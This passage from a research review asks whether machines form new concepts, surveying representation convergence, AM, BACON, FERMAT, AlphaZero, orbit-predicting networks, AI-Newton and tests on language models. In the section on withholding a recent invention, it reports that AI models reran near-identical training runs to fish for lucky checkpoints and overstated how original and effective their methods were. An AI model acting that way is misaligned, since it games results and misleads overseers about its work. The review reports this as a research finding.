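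Better language models scored higher on similarity to vision models, but the scores only reached 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more tasks were more alike. They suggest this is partly because fewer encodings work for many tasks than for a few. They also expect larger networks to be better at finding the best encoding and to tend toward simple ones.

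They support the hypothesis with a proof about an idealised world of separate events. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. With enough data, it will measure the similarity of observations a and b, apart from a constant, as

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together. If beaches and sunsets occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and one sentence, which no other event shares. The sentences about beaches and sunsets then occur together exactly as often as the pictures do, so a network trained on text learns the same similarities as one trained on pictures.

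Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so exactly. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and it is hard to photograph "I believe in the freedom of speech". But the argument seems to work roughly for colours. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur near each other in pictures, and separately by how language models encode their names. Both arrangements resembled how people perceive colours.

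### Tests of the hypothesis

Early follow-up work was favourable. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025), for example, found that the similarities between vision and language models also reflect fine distinctions in human judgements. Since then, the dispute has mostly been about how to measure similarity.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that on some measures even unrelated encodings look more alike when they have more dimensions. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper networks because they have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which caption went with which picture and counting only the similarity that exceeded the shuffled scores. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity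 to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure that compares the whole arrangement of the pictures with that of the captions, but stayed near 0.85 on a measure that counts shared neighbours. They concluded that models increasingly agree on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned the evidence from neighbours. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, even nearest neighbours can be quite different from each other, so two models may agree because the set contains no closer match. With 15 million captioned pictures, the score of one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a set that large, a vision model might match a picture of a car to one of a car in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption to one about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language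 models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets.

Vision and language models still agreed when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of pictures instead of the nearest ten. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange things differently within them. Longer captions increased the agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions probably doesn't fully explain the remaining differences.

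In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found weaknesses in both critiques. The ten nearest of 15 million pictures are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024, so at least part of the fall in the score comes from testing agreement on finer distinctions. The correction for choosing the best match among layers can also distort a trend. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between size and similarity to vision models from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues regard agreement on the whole arrangement as an open question.

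Researchers also disagree about whether better language models are still becoming more like vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the trend levelled off among recent ones when they measured ability by tests of knowledge and reasoning. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this levelling off to poor captions. Across 21 language models, similarity to a vision model correlated at 0.46 with general-knowledge test scores when the captions were short, noisy ones from Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people, and still 0.59 after a language model had cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Similarity didn't correlate significantly with mathematical ability. With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models had similarity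 scores above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind.

### Carrying a concept from one model to another

A more direct test is to move a concept between models and see whether it still works. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) took many English words and calculated, for each word, the direction in a model's internal space that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They then looked for a single rotation that lines up one model's directions with another's.

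They fitted one such rotation on 1,446 words that didn't include "dog" or "elephant". They then took the difference between the directions for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama, a language model trained only on text. They rotated this difference and added it to the encoding of a photograph of a dog in Qwen, a model that also processes images. Qwen then identified the animal in the photograph as an elephant. The method also worked between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text, whichever of the two the difference came from.

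This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the transferred direction changes what the second model does. But people supplied both the words and the 1,000 categories that the classifiers learned. Among language models, similarity also stopped rising at about 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so larger models don't necessarily keep converging.

Rotations also limit the other tests. If one network encodes a shape's position and size separately and another uses the rotated mixtures u and v, every picture has the same neighbours at the same distances in both. The two networks would get a perfect score even though they use different variables.

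### Shared world or shared origins

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. The models may mostly pick up what people put into the data, since people took the pictures, wrote the text, and decided what was worth showing or mentioning. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four language models reliably grouped concepts related by topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. This suggests that the models share knowledge of which words occur together more than a deeper grasp of meaning.

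Networks may also be alike because people build them in similar ways. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random settings scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. A high score can therefore come from the design alone. This casts less doubt on the agreement between pictures and captions, because the language models were all processing the same text. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to make AI systems think like people, which could make the systems converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

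The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* argues more generally that two systems share concepts almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, for example. The essay also describes a game on a board of 36 squares, each black or white. The player moves a cursor, can flip the colour of the square it is on, and gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half.

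A program that has to be short needs the concept of a top half, but one with plenty of memory can store a separate rule for each square instead. If the goal changes, so that the points are for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle, a short program needs the concepts "rim" and "middle" instead, even though the board is the same. The essay concludes that learners need similar senses, surroundings, limitations and goals to converge on the same concepts, which is a much narrower group than the "wide variety" in the hypothesis.

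A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that only the surroundings have to be similar, provided that the learners are capable enough and have goals that require general abilities. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both as science advanced. The defender accepted that a learner could do without natural abstractions by simulating everything in detail, which would take an enormous amount of computation, but argued that a learner has to use them to reason correctly with little computation. Another commenter pointed out that if two players with different goals shared the board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what would happen to the board.

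The game is weak evidence against this version of the hypothesis, because a player with one fixed way to score has about as narrow a goal as possible. If the replies are right, systems with different goals should also share more concepts as their abilities become more general, which researchers could test. But the replies weaken the hypothesis, because it no longer applies to narrow learners. And unless researchers decide in advance what counts as capable, a defender can always say that a learner that fails to converge wasn't capable enough.

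### What convergence would mean for discovery

A concept can be very hard to find even if every capable learner eventually reaches it. One commenter offered the counting numbers as an obvious example of natural abstractions, but children need years to understand number words. Temperature took centuries to define, although the information was present in any sizeable chunk of gas.

Huh and colleagues make a similar point about machines when they call scaling "sufficient, but not necessarily efficient". If they are right, enough data and computing power will tend to produce good concepts without anyone supplying them. That would count against the strong form of the bottleneck claim. But we can't tell from the hypothesis how much is enough. If a method needs a thousand times more data than anyone can collect, it will still need a person to supply the missing concept.

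Most of the networks in these tests learned from text, captions or categories that people had produced, so their agreement is weak evidence of which concepts a machine would find alone. A better test is a learner that gets no human examples, such as a program that masters a game only by playing against itself.

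## What have machines found without being given human concepts?

One of the first programs to form its own mathematical concepts was AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University in the mid-1970s. It started with about a hundred concepts from set theory, such as sets, lists and unions, but no numbers. It also had 243 rules of thumb about what to try next, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025).

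One of AM's rules was to loosen any test that almost nothing passes. AM counted two lists as equal if their first items were equal and the rest of the lists were equal. Random lists almost never pass, so AM tried weaker versions. One version dropped the condition on the first items, so two lists passed whenever they had the same length. AM then replaced every item with the same mark, which turned the lists into tallies. From these it built addition, multiplication, divisors and prime numbers, with Lenat naming the concepts he recognised. It also conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way.

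After that, AM produced little of interest. Lenat first explained this by saying that rules suited to sets worked poorly for primes, so he wrote a successor, EURISKO, that could also change its own rules. EURISKO helped him design fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982, though he claimed about 60% of the credit for himself.

In 1984 Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown gave a different explanation. AM made small changes to short programs in Lisp, a programming language built around lists and functions. Many short Lisp programs express a sensible mathematical idea, so these changes often produced another sensible idea. This worked less often as AM's definitions grew longer. EURISKO's rules were long from the start, and changing them mostly produced nonsense until Lenat designed a language in which they were short. Much of what looked like discovery therefore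 came from the choice of language, just as whether "grue" looks simple depends on the language used. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna objected that Lenat's account of AM didn't always match the program, which makes it harder to tell how much AM did by itself.

### BACON and the choice of variables

BACON, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues developed around 1980, looked for laws in tables of measurements. If two quantities rose together, it divided one by the other. If one rose as the other fell, it multiplied them. If a result stayed constant, BACON reported a law. The table shows how these rules lead from a planet's average distance from the Sun (D, with the Earth's as 1) and the length of its year (P) to Kepler's third law:

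| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies those two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies them to get D³/P², which is constant.

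A later version could also introduce new properties. When different liquids gave different results in mixing experiments, it assigned each liquid a number that works like Black's specific heat.

In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that people had already done the hard part by giving BACON only the relevant variables. Kepler had to work from positions in the sky, seen from a moving Earth, and he spent years on other ideas, such as fitting the orbits around nested solids. Even including a column for D means assuming that planets go round the Sun. The program that found specific heat was given temperatures, which people had taken some 150 years to learn to measure reliably. BACON is good evidence that finding a law can be easy once someone has chosen the right variables, but it provides little evidence about how to choose them.

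### FERMAT and a learned sense of what is interesting

Tsoukalas and colleagues returned to AM's problem with newer tools. Their environment, FERMAT, has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures, which an automatic prover then tries to settle. The rules can build prime numbers from the successor function, which adds one to a number:

1. Applying the successor function n times to x gives addition.
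2. Adding x to itself repeatedly gives multiplication.
3. Asking whether some number times x equals y gives "x divides y".
4. Counting the numbers that divide y gives its number of divisors.
5. Requiring exactly two divisors gives the primes.

At every step, the rules could also make a huge number of useless definitions. FERMAT therefore needs a measure of interest, a short program that scores each concept and steers the search towards those with high scores. Earlier researchers wrote such measures by hand. One of these measures gives higher scores to concepts that many later definitions use, which is close to Carnap's idea of fruitfulness.

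Tsoukalas and colleagues instead evolved the measures with a method called EvoAbstract. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrites the best measures found so far, and the new versions are scored by how many concepts and theorems from a list they lead FERMAT to find. Every eight rounds, a language model also looks for useful parts in the best measures and saves them for reuse, much as DreamCoder does with its solutions. The list for number theory had 180 items, mostly from a textbook. A second list of 67 covered a number system with only 27 elements. This table gives the average number of items found in a one-minute run:

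| Measure of interest | Starting from zero and successor | Starting from basic arithmetic | 27-element system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Fewest construction steps | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 written by GPT-4o | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolved, without saved parts | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

The evolved measures led from zero and successor to addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. When the starting point was arithmetic, they also led to powers and primes. Evolution clearly helped, but saving parts had no clear added benefit. Saving parts sped up progress at first, but then the language model seemed to get stuck on the ones it already had.

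FERMAT also had problems similar to AM's. By the time it reached the primes in a run, it had made so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with the primes. The evolved measures scored equality too highly, which led to many empty statements.

People supplied the rules and the starting concepts, and the language model had learned from human text. More importantly, the measures evolved to find items on a human list, and the researchers judged them by how well they did so. The work shows that a program can learn to search towards known mathematics, but not that its measure would identify a valuable concept nobody had listed.

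Finding theorems about a definition that people have already judged worth making seems easier to automate. In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model three such definitions from topology, all little known and labelled only P1, P2 and P3. In 5 of 20 runs, the model conjectured and proved an important published theorem, that the overlap of two P2 sets is also a P2 set. They avoided GPT-5 because it did too well from the start for the test to be informative.

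### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Researchers such as Richard Sutton often cite it to argue that machines should learn from experience instead of from human knowledge.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the program's neural network. They used probes, simple formulas meant to read information, such as which side has the more valuable pieces, from the network's internal numbers. Repeating this for different layers and stages of training shows where and when a concept becomes readable. Many human concepts became readable during training, although none were there at the start. According to their account, quoted by The Decoder, a news site about AI, the network first learned the value of the pieces,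 then quickly picked up basic opening knowledge, which it refined over hundreds of thousands of further training steps.

This is better evidence for convergence than the agreement between networks trained on human text and pictures. But a probe can only find concepts that someone thought to look for, and a network may not use everything a probe can read from it. Some of these concepts are also hard to avoid, since any chess program will play better if it values a queen above a pawn.

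In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results in another chess network. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. A strong chess network may therefore start from familiar concepts but use others to choose its moves.

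In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people might not have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal space and used optimisation to find candidates, without specifying the concepts in advance. They then filtered out most of the useless candidates by requiring a concept to be teachable, meaning that another AI system could learn it, and to contain information missing from human games.

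For each remaining concept, the researchers chose chess positions that illustrated it and included AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions like these before and after studying examples. Schut and colleagues report that all four improved, but call the study preliminary. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with unusual positions.

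AlphaZero is probably the clearest case in this section of a machine forming useful concepts that people lacked. DeepMind supplied the rules, the search method and the goal of winning, but no chess strategy. But AlphaZero couldn't state its concepts or combine them with others outside chess, and people had to develop a method to extract them. The grandmasters learned from examples instead of definitions, so they may have formed somewhat different concepts from AlphaZero's.

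### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's force. They trained a network of the kind used in language models on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next position accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits.

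The researchers then trained the network further on small sets of examples to see how it would generalise. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have treated two situations alike when the masses, relative positions and relative speeds were alike, but it often didn't. They also gave it 1% of the true forces on the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger test, they trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best match was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula, all equally strange. The same search recovered Newton's law from the answers of a program that received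 the masses and positions directly.

A test with the board game Othello suggests why this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves and then to reconstruct the board. The networks often got pieces wrong, but the incorrect board often allowed the same legal moves as the real one. They had kept the details that mattered for predicting the next move and lost others. This abstraction is reasonable for that task, but not for the wider range of uses that people have for the concept of a board position.

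### Which training choices change the result

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argued that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn that neighbouring bins are close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

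They also varied how many past positions a network could see. With 100 positions, probes of the network explained 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's shape but only about 90% of the variation in the force. With two positions, they explained 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% in the ellipse's shape.

The mathematics explains why two positions favour force. Let r₁ and r₂ be a planet's last two positions, a short time Δt apart. Without any force, the planet would repeat its last step and arrive at r₂ + (r₂ − r₁). With a force, its next position is approximately

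r₃ = 2r₂ − r₁ + a(Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only r₁ and r₂ can get the first two terms by simple arithmetic, so what remains to be learned is the acceleration. A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

This is good evidence that the lack of a force concept came from the set-up rather than from a limit on this kind of network. But the networks that saw more positions also predicted better over long periods, so a designer who cared only about accuracy would have chosen Kepler's solution. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. The assumption that the immediate past is enough isn't specific to gravity, but it still gave the network part of the answer. The researchers also acknowledge that a probe requires someone to know what to look for. Their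 simulated planets all orbited the same fixed sun, so the networks could predict the orbits without a concept of mass.

A probe is also a different test from the one Vafa and colleagues used, which was to have their network learn a new task. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) returned to that kind of test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They gave several networks 25 examples of the force on each orbit and scored whether the predicted forces pointed in the right direction, where 1 means always exactly right. An ordinary network averaged 0.34. A network that received positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its own encoding of each planet would change, averaged 0.54. This is a substantial improvement, but the network still hadn't reliably learned that gravity pulls a planet towards its star, and the result comes from a single training run.

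Christou and colleagues also added a human concept by training networks to output angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five runs, this cut the average squared error in long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14. Training on a similar quantity that isn't constant gave an average error of 2.02. This is only weak evidence that the choice of concept matters, because angular momentum beat the alternative in just three of the five runs.

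In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) conclude from results like those of Vafa and colleagues that researchers can't expect to extract explanations from a network that learned only to predict. They want training itself to reward reusable mechanisms, and they consider finding the right variables a central part of scientific discovery.

### AI-Newton

AI-Newton (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), a program from Peking University, searches explicitly for concepts. It worked through 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and sloping planes. It started with positions, times and the layout of each experiment, but without concepts such as velocity, mass or energy. It could combine quantities using algebra and calculate their rates of change.

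Velocity is easy to define as the rate at which position changes. AI-Newton defined mass by hanging each ball from the same spring and measuring how far the spring stretched. The definition includes this procedure, so the program can measure a ball once and use the result in other experiments.

AI-Newton arrived at conservation of energy in several steps. It found that a quantity based on mass and speed stays constant when balls bounce off each other, so it stored this as a concept and proposed a general law. The law failed when a ball was attached to a spring, because the ball slows down as it stretches the spring. The program revised the law by searching for a simple extra term that would make the total constant again, and found the energy stored in the spring. Adding further terms for gravity gave the conservation of energy. In up to 1,200 attempts, AI-Newton found on average about 90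 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law. It still made the important discoveries when some experiments were removed at random.

This counts against the strong form of the bottleneck claim, at least for known physics, because the program defined explicit concepts and then used them to find others. But Fang and colleagues supplied more than the phrase "without prior physical knowledge" in their title suggests:

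- **Types of object.** The program treated small balls and planets as the same type of object. Seeing that the same laws apply to both was a large part of Newton's achievement.
- **Suitable experiments.** The collisions were elastic, and the only forces were those of springs and gravity. AI-Newton didn't have to deal with friction or soft collisions, the hard cases for Leibniz's "living force".
- **A rule about what to name.** The program stored any quantity that stayed constant in an experiment as a new concept. Physicists had learned from long experience that such quantities are worth looking for.

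AI-Newton also found a second definition of mass, based on how fast a ball bobs on a spring. The first definition, based on how far a spring stretches, measures what physicists call gravitational mass, and the second measures inertial mass. The program detected that the two always agree and kept only one. That is sensible if the aim is a short list of concepts, but Einstein tried to explain why they agree, which led him to general relativity. AI-Newton's formal language could not express this kind of question. Fang and colleagues suggest adding natural language so that the program can express ideas that are hard to write as equations, though this would probably also give it many of the human concepts it was meant to do without.

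## Do language models form new concepts or reuse those in their training text?

AI-Newton had no way to represent the question of why its two definitions of mass agree. Language models, by contrast, start with words for nearly everything people have written about, so when one produces a good idea, it is hard to tell whether the idea is new or came from its training text.

A search of the training text can miss an idea that is expressed in other words or applied to another subject, so it doesn't settle whether a model formed the concept itself. A test question can also give the answer away. For example, asking why red light never knocks electrons out of a metal plate, however bright it is, already picks out the fact that led Einstein to light quanta. A model may also fail a test when it has the right concept but lacks the skill to use it. Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by hiding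 a rule in scattered examples, inventing puzzles, leaving out all text after a certain date, and withholding a single recent invention.

### Rules hidden in scattered examples

One way to rule out recall is to give a real thing a made-up name. Suppose researchers call a city "City 50" and train a model on many separate statements about it, such as that it is 340 km from London, that it is 880 km from Berlin, and that it is 1,050 km from Madrid. No single statement identifies the city, and nobody has written down what City 50 is. If the model answers "Paris" when asked which city this is, it must have combined the statements.

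In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) gave models five tasks of this general kind. After training, the models could state the hidden information without writing out any reasoning first, and could use it in tasks unlike those they had trained on. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Training on the examples sometimes worked even where putting them in a prompt failed. That fits Asvin G.'s view that language models change their concepts during training but not while they work on a problem.

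Later work found that models trained to behave in a certain way can often describe the behaviour, much as Gemma could describe its new words. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions this result, but its main finding is that models can explain new examples using facts from earlier in their training. Zahavy's claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction therefore seems too strong, at least when the model has already read something that would explain the examples, which Einstein had not.

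The City 50 test has the same limit. The model works out something nobody told it, but it already had the concept of Paris. If the hidden rule were "multiply by three and add two", the model would only be combining operations it already knew. A harder test would hide a rule that is awkward to state in existing words, then check whether the model invents a name for it and uses that name in later problems.

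### Puzzles with unfamiliar rules

Researchers can also invent rules that are unlikely to appear in any training text. The best-known collection of tasks built on such rules is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed 1,000 tasks by hand. In an early competition that allowed three guesses per task, the best program solved about 21% of the hidden tasks.

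Language models now score far higher than that. But a correct answer doesn't show which rule produced it. *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022) illustrates this with an older test called RAVEN. Each RAVEN puzzle is a three-by-three array of figures with the last one missing, and the solver picks the missing figure from eight choices. The designers created the wrong answers by altering the right one. If the right answer is a small black square, the others might include a large black square, a small white square and a small black triangle. Most of the choices are then small, black or square, so a program can find the answer by combining the most common features, without using the puzzle. Networks given only the choices scored over 90%, while people given the whole puzzle averaged 84%.

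Odouard and Mitchell tested two networks that couldn't use this trick because they scored each choice separately. The researchers wrote 290 new puzzles about two concepts that the networks seemed to have learned: a feature staying the same along a row, and a feature steadily increasing or decreasing.

| Network | Original test | New "sameness" puzzles | New "progression" puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
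| MRNet | 73% | 49% | 44% |
| SCL | 89% | 62% | 68% |

In their sample puzzles, SCL could follow an increase in a shape's size or its number of sides, but not an increase in the number of shapes. They found a similar gap with the program that came second in the ARC competition. It had solved a task whose rule was roughly "move everything to the red boundary", but solved only one of 12 new tasks about boundaries.

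Twelve tasks is a very small sample. Odouard and Mitchell also hadn't yet tried the new puzzles on people, so some may just have been harder. These programs were much more limited than current language models, so their scores are weak evidence of what is possible now. The method is still useful, because someone who has the concept of a boundary should be able to use it in many different tasks.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, still thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In an interview introduced in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" and recommends adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. One warning she gives is about Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. He usually gave the right answer,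 but he found it by watching his questioner's posture and face.

Solving every variation of every ARC task wouldn't show that a system can form new concepts. Chollet designed the tasks to require no specialist knowledge. He built them from simple notions such as inside, above, rotation and sameness, which some psychologists think people have from infancy, and each task combines these notions in a new way.

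### Models trained only on old text

A more ambitious idea is to train a model on text from before a discovery and see whether it can make the discovery itself. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested a cutoff of 1911 and general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, as the target. Success would be impressive, but the training text could include one of the main assumptions that Zahavy says the model would have to invent. Einstein had published in 1907 the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.

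Several teams have tried something similar on a smaller scale. 张 (2026) describes one attempt in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that draws on a report in *Nature*. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 to see whether it would come up with quantum mechanics and relativity. He told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and about Einstein's thought experiment with a lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books without connecting the observations.

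The remark about pulses may not have been new either. Nineteenth-century books discuss Newton's theory that light consists of particles, so the model could have applied an old idea to the observation Hla gave it. The hint about the lift was Einstein's own route to general relativity, so a model that succeeded with it would have shown only that it could develop an idea it had been given.

Hla's failures are also weak evidence about what larger models could do. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares how well several historical models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. The figures below are the average number of bits a model needs to encode one byte, or roughly one letter, so lower is better:

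| Model | Parameters | Cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 | 1.65 | 1.96 |
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 3.3 billion | 1900 | 1.46 | 2.04 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 1.14 | 1.61 |
| Llama 3.1, for comparison | 8 billion | 2023 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

The comparison is rough because each model has a different cutoff. But Llama 3.1 was already a modest model when it came out in 2024, and it predicts text from its own period much better than any of the historical models do.

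Poor text quality is part of the problem. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, explain that all text from before 1931 has to be transcribed from paper, and that ordinary scanning software makes many mistakes. With the same amount of computing power, a model trained on the software's output did only 30% as well as one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software that uses AI is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

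Later text also gets in through misdated documents and through recent introductions or footnotes in old books. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, but talkie still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. 张 reports that it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) mentions a Chinese model with a cutoff of 1424 whose developer later found eighteenth-century editorial text in 19% of the documents. To turn talkie into a chatbot, Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to rate its answers and hold practice conversations with it.

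The table can't rule out such leaks. All the historical models predict later text worse than earlier text, as expected if their training data are mostly clean. But a few pages on quantum theory would hardly change an average over a large collection, and they might be enough for a model to produce the idea that researchers are testing for.

Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machine Alan Turing described in 1936, but they don't report a result. They tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, after seeing a few examples. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The larger models did better, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples.

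In the best case, talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it had to write one that decodes it. It copied the program and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, though a model that makes many near-copies of an example will sometimes change the right symbol by luck. Either way, only the notation was new to talkie, since mathematicians had known about inverse functions long before 1930.

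### Withholding a recent invention

Current models are far more capable than talkie, and researchers can still test them on anything people invented after their training text ends. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one such test by the research group Epoch AI. The withheld invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips and no internet access.

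Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the same amount of time, because it made training much slower. Even this improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. In their reports, both models presented their methods as more original and more effective than they were.

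Epoch also tested models that had the concept behind SDPO, and they fell short too. GPT-6 Astra, which had apparently memorised the paper, got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to build it but stopped after several experiments with poor results. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when Epoch gave it the paper. So some of the shortfall came from difficulty in making a known idea work, and the 15% figure, which covers only one invention, doesn't show how much came from lacking the idea.

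*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a related test with less emphasis on scores. Agents spent six days on the central question of each of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both pieces of work. Two cases are too few to show whether the agents lacked good ideas or good judgement about which ideas to pursue.

### Agents against 28 researchers

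Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report very different results in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They asked teams of five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), in small language models. The agents worked for up to 48 hours on each kind. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results with one another.

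Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour each method closed. For example, a method that raises a model's honest answers from 60% to 90% closes three quarters of the gap. The best methods worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

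The agents mostly built on published methods. About sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a 2023 approach in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of their methods for power seeking used another well-known technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial survey of earlier research, the agents closed 21% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29%, though the researchers ran each version only once.

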